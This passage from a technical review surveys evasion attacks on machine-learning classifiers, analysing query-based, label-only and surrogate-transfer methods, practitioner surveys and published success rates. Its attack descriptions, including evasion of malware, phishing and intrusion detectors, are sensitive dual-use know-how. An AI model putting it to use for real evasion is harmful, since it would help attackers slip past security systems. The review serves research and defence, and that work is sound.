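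The choice of test also affects the ranking. Almost every untargeted attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models when the budget is large, so those tests barely distinguish one attack from another. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. One attack did well in most of the hard tests but did worse than others on one of the defended models, so good results on some models do not guarantee success against the next.

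### Changes that a real file can carry

Each pixel in an image can change independently, and the result is still an image. Programs, web pages and network connections are less flexible. Detectors for them often work on features, which are numbers computed from the object, such as file size. Researchers call the set of possible feature values the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. An attack in feature space may produce values that no real object has.

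A detector might look at three features of a network connection: packet count, total bytes and average bytes per packet. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500. A gradient attack might raise the average to 520 without changing the other two features. That changes one feature by only 4%, but no connection can have 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 520.

Vassilev and colleagues describe several attempts to deal with this problem. FENCE, a framework for white-box attacks, builds the dependencies between features into the gradient search. Sheatsley and co-authors learn the constraints and project each adversarial example onto values that satisfy them. An attacker also needs to know how to build an object with those values, so Pierazzi and co-authors formalised attacks in the problem space itself and produced feasible adversarial examples of Android malware.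 *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, likewise allows attackers to use gradients on hand-designed features provided that they can make the resulting changes in practice.

The altered object must also keep its original function. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict version of this requirement for poisoning, in which the altered code must produce the same output as the original for the same input. Inserting code that never runs or renaming variables can meet this requirement.

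Such edits show why a norm is a poor way to limit changes to programs. Adding a long block of code that never runs may change many features by a large amount without affecting what the program does, while changing a single byte of an instruction may stop the program from running. A small ε can therefore exclude changes that do the attack no harm and allow changes that would ruin it. Robust accuracy measured this way may be too high or too low. An attacker who could alter the feature values after the system had computed them would escape these constraints, but would need access to the inside of the system.

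Network intrusion detection shows how much these constraints matter. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises one earlier study of practicality for considering only feature-space attacks, and two others for ignoring that modern models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and that its designers did not intend outsiders to query it. It argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the detector and no queries.

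This argument conveniently supports the paper's own proposal to avoid resource-intensive defences. It is strong against white-box attacks but weaker against query-based ones, because an attacker can try a connection and see whether the detector blocks it.

### What attackers have done to deployed systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence about real attackers. It studied a commercial detector of phishing pages that combined several models and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, or about 2%. These were the cropped, masked and blurred images mentioned earlier. In slides, Apruzzese mentions about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, so the 4,600 may be only part of what the detector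 flagged.

The study shows that people try to evade such detectors, and that simple tricks can at least make a detector uncertain. It cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks, because a skilled attacker would want the detector to confidently accept a page as harmless, and such a page would not have been among the uncertain cases.

Apruzzese also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, and found no evidence that any stemmed from adversarial examples. This is consistent with the paper's title, but victims can't report attacks they never notice.

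Black-box evasion does not require gradients, because attackers can use random search or trial and error instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models a gradient-free attacker as someone who runs much the same search as a gradient-based attacker, but tries random changes and keeps the best.

Vassilev and colleagues include some cases that differ greatly from the attacks in most research papers. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or images of other people. In a 2022 case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A pixel budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image's pixels, isn't a useful way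 to describe a disguise such as a wig.

Researchers have also evaded commercial products, including malware detectors and an email filter. Vassilev and colleagues call these demonstrations, not attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It found that some were attacks by academics with no malicious purpose, and some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. A successful demonstration does not prove that anyone has a good reason to evade the system.

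### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners avoid some of these problems because they can cover systems that nobody has attacked yet. The most recently published one is also the least informative about evasion. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Eight had worked with neural networks, and when asked which attack was most likely to apply to them, five chose poisoned training data and two chose altered inputs.

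These opinions come from very few people and cannot establish which threat is more common. Kakkad and colleagues also report, based on six statistical tests, that concern about attacks was linked to a background in security or privacy. Only one of the three links they report would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In a separate part of the study, 15 students tried exercises on poisoning, which provides no evidence about evasion.

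In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners about access to systems, which is easier to report reliably than the likelihood of an attack. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the questionnaire, and 201 answered all of it. White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, and 4.1% reported that third parties had both. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that third parties could access the inputs, whether or not they could also access the model. In a sample of 271, these shares are about 11 and 94 people.

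This supports NIST's description of black-box attacks as more practical, since about eight times as many systems met the requirements. Even so, 48.1% of respondents said that outsiders could not query their model at all. Grosse and colleagues describe the 4.1% as vulnerable, but they measured access and did not attack any systems. Some of those models might have withstood an attack, and some systems reported as closed might have had openings their owners did not know about.

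The sample also limits what the percentages can show. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and almost half of the respondents were in northern or southern Europe. Their estimated margin of error, about 6 percentage points, covers only chance variation, not the effects of how they recruited. The answers are now more than three years old, and companies may have changed what they expose since then.

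Just over half of the respondents reported using between 10 and 1,000 features, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If the linear classifier described earlier had only 100 inputs, with the same weights and attack budget, the attack would shift its score by about 0.03 instead of 0.96. Models with fewer inputs may have larger weights, which would offset some of the difference, but results from images may still overstate the effect of tiny changes on other kinds of data.

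Grosse and colleagues also compared query limits in practice with the number of queries that attacks need. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries.

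The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system with no query limit also permits 500 queries. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for any of those eight attacks. The criticism applies better to the top-k experiment by Suya and colleagues, since only about 17% of respondents allowed 100,000 queries or more.

The survey does not show what those queries would return. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether systems withhold confidence scores, but dropped the question after pre-tests because it was too specific for such a varied group. It is therefore unclear how many of these systems are open to score-based attacks and how many only to label-based ones.

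## Black-box evasion by querying the target model

A black-box attacker can query a model but cannot read its parameters. To find a small input change that raises the loss, the attacker has to infer the right direction from the model's outputs, whereas a white-box attacker can compute the full gradient with one backpropagation. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the outputs include confidence scores or only a label.

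### Estimating a gradient from scores

Score-based attacks calculate the loss from the model's confidence scores. Many use the margin instead of cross-entropy. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so when it is negative, the model predicts the wrong class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based query attack as an attempt to make the margin negative within a perturbation budget and a limit on queries.

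To measure the slope for a single pixel value, the attacker moves that value up and down by a small step h and compares the two losses. Write eᵢ for a change of 1 in the i-th value alone, and L′ᵢ and L″ᵢ for the slope and curvature of the loss in that direction. Then, leaving out terms in h³ and above:

L(x + h·eᵢ) ≈ L(x) + h·L′ᵢ + ½h²·L″ᵢ

L(x − h·eᵢ) ≈ L(x) − h·L′ᵢ + ½h²·L″ᵢ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both L(x) and the curvature, which leaves the two-sided finite-difference estimate:

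L′ᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

A one-sided estimate compares L(x + h·eᵢ) with L(x) and needs about half as many queries, but the curvature of L adds an error that the two-sided estimate cancels. For t³ at t = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 with the two-sided estimate and 3.31 with the one-sided estimate.

Estimating a full gradient takes many queries because each pixel value needs two. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Seven steps of projected gradient descent, the number that Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10, would take about 2.1 million. For images of 299 by 299, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) give a figure of 536,406 queries per gradient in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. ZOO avoided the full calculation by working through a few coordinates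 at a time. Even so, according to Ilyas and colleagues, the methods available before theirs needed on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier.

### Random directions and their noise

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and queries the model a short way along it in both directions. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along u. The attacker multiplies u by that slope and averages over m directions:

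ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σⱼ [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

Here σ sets how far each probe moves from the input. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, each term in the sum is approximately 2σ(g·uⱼ)uⱼ, where g is the true gradient. The part of uⱼ along g always contributes in the direction of g, while the rest is equally likely to point either way and averages to zero. The estimate takes 2m queries regardless of image size.

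The gradient estimate is noisy. With 25 directions, or 50 queries, on a 224 by 224 image, the random part of the estimate is about √(150,528/25), or 78, times as long as the gradient. If all the true slopes had the same size, the estimate would get the sign right for about 50.5% of the pixel values, barely better than chance.

That half a percentage point still helps because it applies to 150,528 values. A step based on these signs would raise a linear loss by about 1% as much as a step based on the true ones, but with about one six-thousandth of the queries, so it would raise the loss about 60 times as much per query. Halving the noise takes four times as many directions, so an attacker does better to take many rough steps than a few accurate ones. Slopes at neighbouring pixels also tend to be similar, and an attack called Bandit uses this to choose better directions (*Random Logit Scaling*,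 2026).

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 queries and used its sign in projected gradient descent. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 images, choosing a random target label for each and limiting the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 gradient estimates. The median attack would have cost about $22 at the prices they quote for one commercial service at the time. These results are now dated, but they showed that the attack did not require millions of queries.

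The result is harder to reproduce outside a laboratory than it looks, because Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the probes that way would distort or erase most of these small changes. An attacker limited to such files needs larger changes, over which the loss is less close to linear.

### Square Attack

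An attacker can also try random changes to the input and keep those that work, without using a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this kind of random search as common in query-based attacks. Its best-known form is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The ℓ∞ version works roughly as follows.

1. Start from a version of the image that already uses the full budget ε.
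2. Pick a square at a random position, and set each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the loss has improved, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Using the full budget every time makes sense for the same reason as in the fast gradient sign method. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small patches of an image. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, so a single query tests changes to 7,500 color values at once.

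Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. They also report that it can beat gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. This shows a weakness in those particular white-box attacks, since an attacker with the whole model could run Square Attack too. Some defences make a model's gradients useless without removing its adversarial examples, and this doesn't affect an attack that doesn't use local gradients.

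Random search also works on models that have no usable gradients. For neural networks, Suya and colleagues report that gradient estimation is better at finding the smallest change that fools the model, while gradient-free search tends to do better within a fixed perturbation budget, especially an ℓ∞ one.

Query counts for Square Attack vary widely with the test. It averaged 2,317 queries in the comparison by Suya and colleagues described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries and a success rate of 99.8% on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. However, it gives both an ℓ2 limit of 5 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for this result. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 0.05 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 19.4, nearly four times the ℓ2 limit. The two limits therefore describe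 very different attacks, and it is unclear which one took 401 queries.

### Finding the boundary from labels

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave that label unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The attacker therefore starts on the far side of the decision boundary, with an input the model already misclassifies, and moves it towards the original image.

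Bisection finds the boundary between the two. Suppose that the starting input is at distance 10 from the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, at distance 5. If the model mislabels it, the boundary lies between 0 and 5; otherwise it lies between 5 and 10. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries it has shrunk from 10 to 10/1,024, or just under 0.01. Another ten would narrow it to about 0.00001. (If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection still finds one of the crossings.)

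Locating the boundary along one line therefore takes few queries, but choosing a line along which the boundary is close to the original image is hard. Boundary Attack, which Brendel and co-authors published in 2018, searches for such a line with a random walk. From a mislabelled point near the boundary, it proposes a random sideways step and then a small step towards the original image. The attacker keeps the result if the model still mislabels it and otherwise discards it. The walk is slow because the attacker learns from each reply only whether one random proposal was acceptable.

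HopSkipJumpAttack gets more out of the labels by estimating which way the boundary faces. In each round, the attacker:

1. bisects to a point on the boundary
2. queries B points scattered at random around it, at distances set by a small radius δ
3. averages the random directions, with a plus sign for those the model mislabels and a minus sign for the rest
4. steps along this average, deeper into the mislabelled region, and bisects back towards the original image.

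With φ equal to +1 for a mislabelled point and −1 for any other, step 3 is:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵦ) · uᵦ

This is much like the NES formula, with a sign in place of a measured slope, and it loses little accuracy. On a perfectly flat boundary in a 224 by 224 image, 50 labels give a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is about 0.015, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The two-sided NES estimate reaches about 0.013, also with 50 queries.

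Labels are at a disadvantage mostly because the attacker can estimate a direction from them only at the boundary, and first reaches the boundary at a point that looks nothing like the original. If the probes are too small to cross the boundary, they all return the same label and the round is wasted. With 100 probes and 10 bisection queries per round, a limit of 1,000 queries allows nine rounds, each with a direction that is almost entirely noise.

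In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues instead estimated a score from the labels alone. They added random noise to the current image 50 times and counted how often the model still returned the target label. Each gradient estimate needed this count at 50 points, or 2,500 queries. On the same network and with the same budget as before, the targeted attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the model also returned the score of its top label, the median was 49,624.

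### Using what attackers know about images

Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, largely because they search fewer possibilities. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can restrict the search to patterns in which every value moves up or down by the same amount r. For each pattern d there is a smallest r that changes the label:

g(d) = the smallest r for which x + r·d gets a wrong label

The attack succeeds once g(d) is at most ε. The RayS attack starts with a plus sign everywhere and finds g(d) by bisection. It then flips the signs in one half of the image, keeps the flip if g(d) falls, does the same with the other half, and moves on to quarters, eighths and so on. A successor, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two flips instead of measuring g(d) precisely for each.

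Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove under some assumptions that searches of this kind approach the sign pattern that the fast gradient sign method would use. They also cite earlier findings that recovering the signs of only the largest 20 to 30% of the slopes is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

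Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduce the search further. For ℓ∞ attacks, they create a coarse pattern of at most 18 by 18 tiles in three colour channels, or 972 numbers, and enlarge it to cover the image. They choose each pattern by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of a function to the points already tried and uses it to pick the next one.

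In this attack, though, the statistical model has almost nothing to learn from, because the function equals −1 on every query until the label changes, and then the attack stops. Shukla and colleagues point out that the method still avoids patterns close to those that have failed, which amounts to spacing out its guesses. Much of the attack's strength must therefore come from the patterns themselves. One of their tests, on ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 20, supports this. Smooth low-frequency patterns succeeded on about 64 to 67% of images, compared with 33% for random vectors.

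DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, uses prior knowledge of images before it sends any queries. It measures which spatial frequencies vary most in the image itself and draws a starting pattern with the same balance of frequencies. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary along this pattern was 0.078, compared with 0.363 along Gaussian noise and 0.518 along the all-plus pattern that RayS starts from. The budget was 0.05, so DPAttack had much less distance left to remove through queries.

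However, the new starting pattern did no better than the all-plus pattern when followed by ADBA's search. Both reached a 75.5% success rate in a test on a vision transformer with up to 500 queries. ADBA's search splits the image into equal parts, which breaks up the blocks that make the new pattern effective. DPAttack instead flips each block of matching signs as a unit, so on ImageNet it searches over roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units rather than about 150,000 values. With this search, the success rate rose to 85.5%.

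Other attacks get their prior knowledge from a surrogate model, whose adversarial examples can serve as starting points for queries.

### When are 1,000 queries enough?

Vassilev and colleagues state that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They rely on a paper about a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, almost certainly the one by Shukla and colleagues, so readers can check the claim against that paper and later results.

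All the attacks in the table use only the model's predicted labels and were limited to 1,000 queries per image. The 2020 rows, included for historical context, come from Shukla and colleagues, and the 2026 rows come from Liu and colleagues. The published average query counts cover only the images on which an attack succeeded. The last column adds the queries used on failed images, assuming 1,000 for each, and divides the total by the number of successes.

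| Attack | Target | Goal and budget | Success | Average queries, successes only | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ℓ2 of 5 | 7.0% | 904 | 14,000 |
| Boundary Attack (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ℓ2 of 5 | 8.5% | 655 | 11,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ℓ2 of 5 | 20.1% | 64 | 4,000 |
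| Bayesian optimisation (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ℓ∞ of 0.05 | 67.5% | 46 | 530 |
| Bayesian optimisation (2020) | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Untargeted, ℓ∞ of 0.05 | 44.3% | 72 | 1,300 |
| Bayesian optimisation (2020) | CIFAR-10, small network | Targeted, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 48.9% | 149 | 1,200 |
| DPAttack (2026) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ℓ∞ of 0.05 | 97.5% | 131 | 160 |
| DPAttack (2026) | ObjectNet, CLIP | Untargeted, ℓ∞ of 0.05 | 78.5% | 186 | 460 |
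| DPAttack (2026) | ImageNet, adversarially trained WideResNet | Untargeted, budget not given with the result | 48.5% | 191 | 1,300 |
| DPAttack (2026) | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet | Untargeted, budget not given with the result | 21.0% | 205 | 4,000 |

NIST's word "typically" was too strong for the 2020 evidence. The cited attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on two-thirds of images against one ImageNet network and on fewer than half against another. The averages of 46 and 72 queries look low because they exclude the images on which the attack failed.

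The result also depended on a large perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness levels, about 1.6 times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is 19.4. With an ℓ2 budget of 20, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 66.7%, but its success rate fell to 37.2% with a budget of 10 and 20.1% with a budget of 5. Shukla and colleagues wrote that HopSkipJumpAttack needed more than 10,000 queries to produce small changes.

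Six years later, the claim is much closer to true for ordinary image classifiers. With the same architecture, norm, budget and query limit as the 67.5% result, DPAttack reached a 97.5% success rate, and half of its successes took 36 queries or fewer. Its success rate within 100 queries was 66%. ADBA reached 93.5% within 1,000 queries, so the improvement does not depend on one attack.

The comparison with 2020 is not exact, because Liu and colleagues tested 200 images and Shukla and colleagues tested 1,000. The four-point difference between DPAttack and ADBA amounts to eight images. The results for the older baselines also need careful interpretation. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images with up to 500 queries and on 21.0% with up to 5,000, which may reflect how the attack was set up as much as its real limits.

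CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, took more queries to fool on ObjectNet, a set of photographs chosen to show objects in unfamiliar contexts. DPAttack fooled it on 78.5% of images within 1,000 queries, 88.5% within 3,000, and 98% within 15,000. Even at the highest limit, the median successful attack took fewer than 100 queries. A statement about how many queries an attack "typically" needs can therefore be true of the median and still mislead someone who wants to stop every attack, because a few images take a hundred times as many.

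These results help reconcile some statements that appear to conflict. *Random Logit Scaling* says that strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. Both label-only figures are reasonable for small changes or older methods, but neither describes untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

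A query count below 1,000 can also come from a test with no comparable limit on how much the image changes. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs a version of HopSkipJumpAttack with 360 or 720 queries per image. This version alters the compressed representation from which a generator produces the image, without limiting the size of that change.

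Targeted attacks are further from NIST's figure. Shukla and colleagues reported 48.9% on CIFAR-10 at double the budget they used for untargeted attacks, and 26.2% on MNIST, where the limit was 0.3. Researchers are still working on the low-query version of this problem. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) proposes an attack that uses the edges in an image.

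The claim is weakest for adversarially trained models. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on just under half of the ImageNet images and about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images. A variant using the fixed block size that had worked best overall did only slightly better, succeeding on 50.5% and 22.5%. With 200 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between attacks mean little here. *RobustBlack* (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images, which cuts that margin to about 1.4 points.

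These success rates are low partly because some images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so no number of queries would find one. If the best possible white-box attack would fool a model on 25% of images, a black-box attack that fools it on 21% has already found adversarial examples for most of the images that have them. Without that white-box figure for the same model and perturbation budget, nobody can tell whether a failed attack ran out of queries or had no adversarial example to find.

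For adversarially trained models, then, reducing queries may not be the "primary challenge" that Vassilev and colleagues describe. That description fits ordinary models better, where adversarial examples are plentiful, although by 2026 the best untargeted attacks on standard image benchmarks had largely solved the problem of reducing queries. The remaining queries matter more in practice on some services than on others, since an owner who monitors traffic may flag an attacker long before the thousandth query.

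## Black-box evasion by transfer from a surrogate model

An owner who monitors queries has nothing to monitor while an attacker works on a different model. A transfer attack has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate model, either by downloading one or by training it.
2. Build an adversarial example on the surrogate, using its gradients in a white-box attack such as PGD.
3. Submit the result to the target.

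Nothing guarantees that the last step will work, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out.

### Fitting the attack too closely to the surrogate

Fooling the surrogate is easy, but the same input often fails on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. The table gives percentage success rates for four untargeted attacks built on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

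| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on all seven other ordinary models in the test. The usual explanation is that each extra step overfits to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that other models lack. MI-FGSM reduces this overfitting by adding each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, so that a single unusual gradient has less influence. Other methods average the gradient over nearby points, transform the image before each step, or attack several surrogates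 at once.

The single step may also do well because it makes a larger change. It moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, while ten steps of a tenth of the budget move a value that far only if its slope never changes sign. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested four commercial image services and found that success depended much more on the ℓ2 size of a change than on its ℓ∞ size. In its object classification test, FGSM caused about 7 percentage points more errors than PGD.

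Success rates of this kind also include mistakes the target would have made without the attack. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target misclassifies, and their adversarially trained target misclassified about 40% under even the weakest attacks. Much of that 40% is probably ordinary error.

### Training on the target's answers

An attacker who can send some queries can train the surrogate on images labelled by the target, so it learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Without queries, the attacker can build an ensemble of different surrogates and look for a change to an image that makes all of them misclassify it. Jalwana and colleagues tried both approaches against standard ImageNet networks, using surrogates that distinguished only two classes.

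With no queries, a single surrogate lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.5 percentage points on average, and an ensemble of three lowered it by 33.6. Training a surrogate on the target's answers helped less than using an ensemble. Labels for 100,000 blended images per class improved the query-free attack by about 3.5 points. A second method improved the attack by 5.1 points and needed a tenth as many images because it chose them near the target's decision boundary. It pushed a photograph towards another class, then used bisection to find where the target's label changed.

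In this test, two extra surrogates therefore helped more than 10,000 labelled images per class. This may not hold for surrogates with more classes, because they have more to learn from the target's outputs.

### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one boundary tends to cross the other. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into something measurable. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and ĝ for the surrogate's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by:

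ε · (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

A white-box attacker would move along g and gain ε·‖g‖. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction of that gain equal to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

If the cosine is 0.1, the transfer attack achieves only a tenth of the white-box increase in loss. But on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker estimating the gradient from random directions would need about 3,000 queries to find a direction as good.

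The formula also contains ‖g‖, which depends only on the target. Some models are easier to fool whatever surrogate the attacker uses, and Demontis and colleagues identify this vulnerability as one of two main factors in transfer. The other is the surrogate's complexity, or how freely it can fit its training data. A complex surrogate has an uneven loss, with many small peaks that depend on the particular training examples. An attack that climbs one of those peaks may not work on a model that lacks that peak.

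In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the target. For all five types of surrogate, attacks transferred better from a simpler, more strongly regularised version (one penalised more for fitting its training data too closely) than from a complex one. Simpler targets were also harder to fool than complex targets of the same type. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well, so the attacker needed little data. The same pattern appeared in Android malware detection, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove them.

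These models were small; the neural networks for digits had two hidden layers of 50 units each. But Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found much the same on larger networks by stopping the surrogate's training early. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, attacks from a fully trained ResNet-18 left a separately trained ResNet-18 with 15.6% accuracy, while attacks from the best partly trained version left it with 2.2%. For GoogLeNet, a different architecture, the figures were 26.6% and 5.6%.

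The partly trained surrogates had gradients more like the targets' and a less sharply curved loss than fully trained ones. Gradient similarity often stayed high late in training, after transfer had begun to decline, so it did not explain the results by itself. A statistical model that combined similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. MobileNetV2 was an exception. Stopping early gave it no clear advantage on ImageNet, which fits the pattern because its curvature did not dip partway through training.

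Mao and colleagues dispute that simpler surrogates are better against commercial services. The depth of the surrogate made no clear difference in object classification, although in gender classification a 50-layer network did about two points worse than an 18-layer one. Much of this disagreement is about how to define complexity. Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and co-authors varied regularisation within one type of model. The depth of a network does not determine how smooth its loss is.

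### Hidden knowledge of the target

If similar training produces similar gradients, a study that trains the surrogate and target on the same data will make transfer look easier than it would be for an outside attacker. Jalwana and colleagues list 18 earlier attack techniques, and researchers had tested 16 of them on surrogates and targets with overlapping training data. Attackers in these tests also knew how many classes the target had.

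To remove this advantage, they collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and trained surrogates on a cleaned subset of about 25 classes. The targets were ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on the same data and classes as the targets. The table shows the drop in the targets' average accuracy, in percentage points.

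| Surrogate ensemble | Separate data, about 25 classes | Same data, same 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Hidden knowledge added between 4 and 14 points, but most of the attack's effect remained without it. The data and the classes changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The surrogates with separate data were also trained on only about 1,000 images per class, so weaker training may explain some of the gap. More classes usually helped, but the last ensemble did slightly better with 14 classes, at 61.0 points, than with about 25.

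*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) separates these influences. The researchers trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They attacked each detector with examples built on every other one, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one of these three respects.

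Which shared property helped most depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, sharing an architecture with the target raised the success rate most, by 22.3 points. With an attack that averages the loss over small random rotations, shifts and other distortions, sharing the type of pretraining added 21.3 points and sharing the training data added 19.0. All the detectors had the same two classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the effect of sharing training data. An attacker who downloads a popular pretrained model may unknowingly gain a similar advantage if the target's owner started from the same model.

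### Shared features and robust surrogates

Another explanation of transfer is that different models learn to rely on the same fragile patterns. A faint texture that is common in photographs of one class, for example, can predict the label well but be easy to alter. A model trained only for accuracy will use such patterns, and other models trained on similar data will tend to find them too, so a small change that reverses the pattern fools them all. This complements the explanation based on boundaries by offering a reason why the boundaries are alike.

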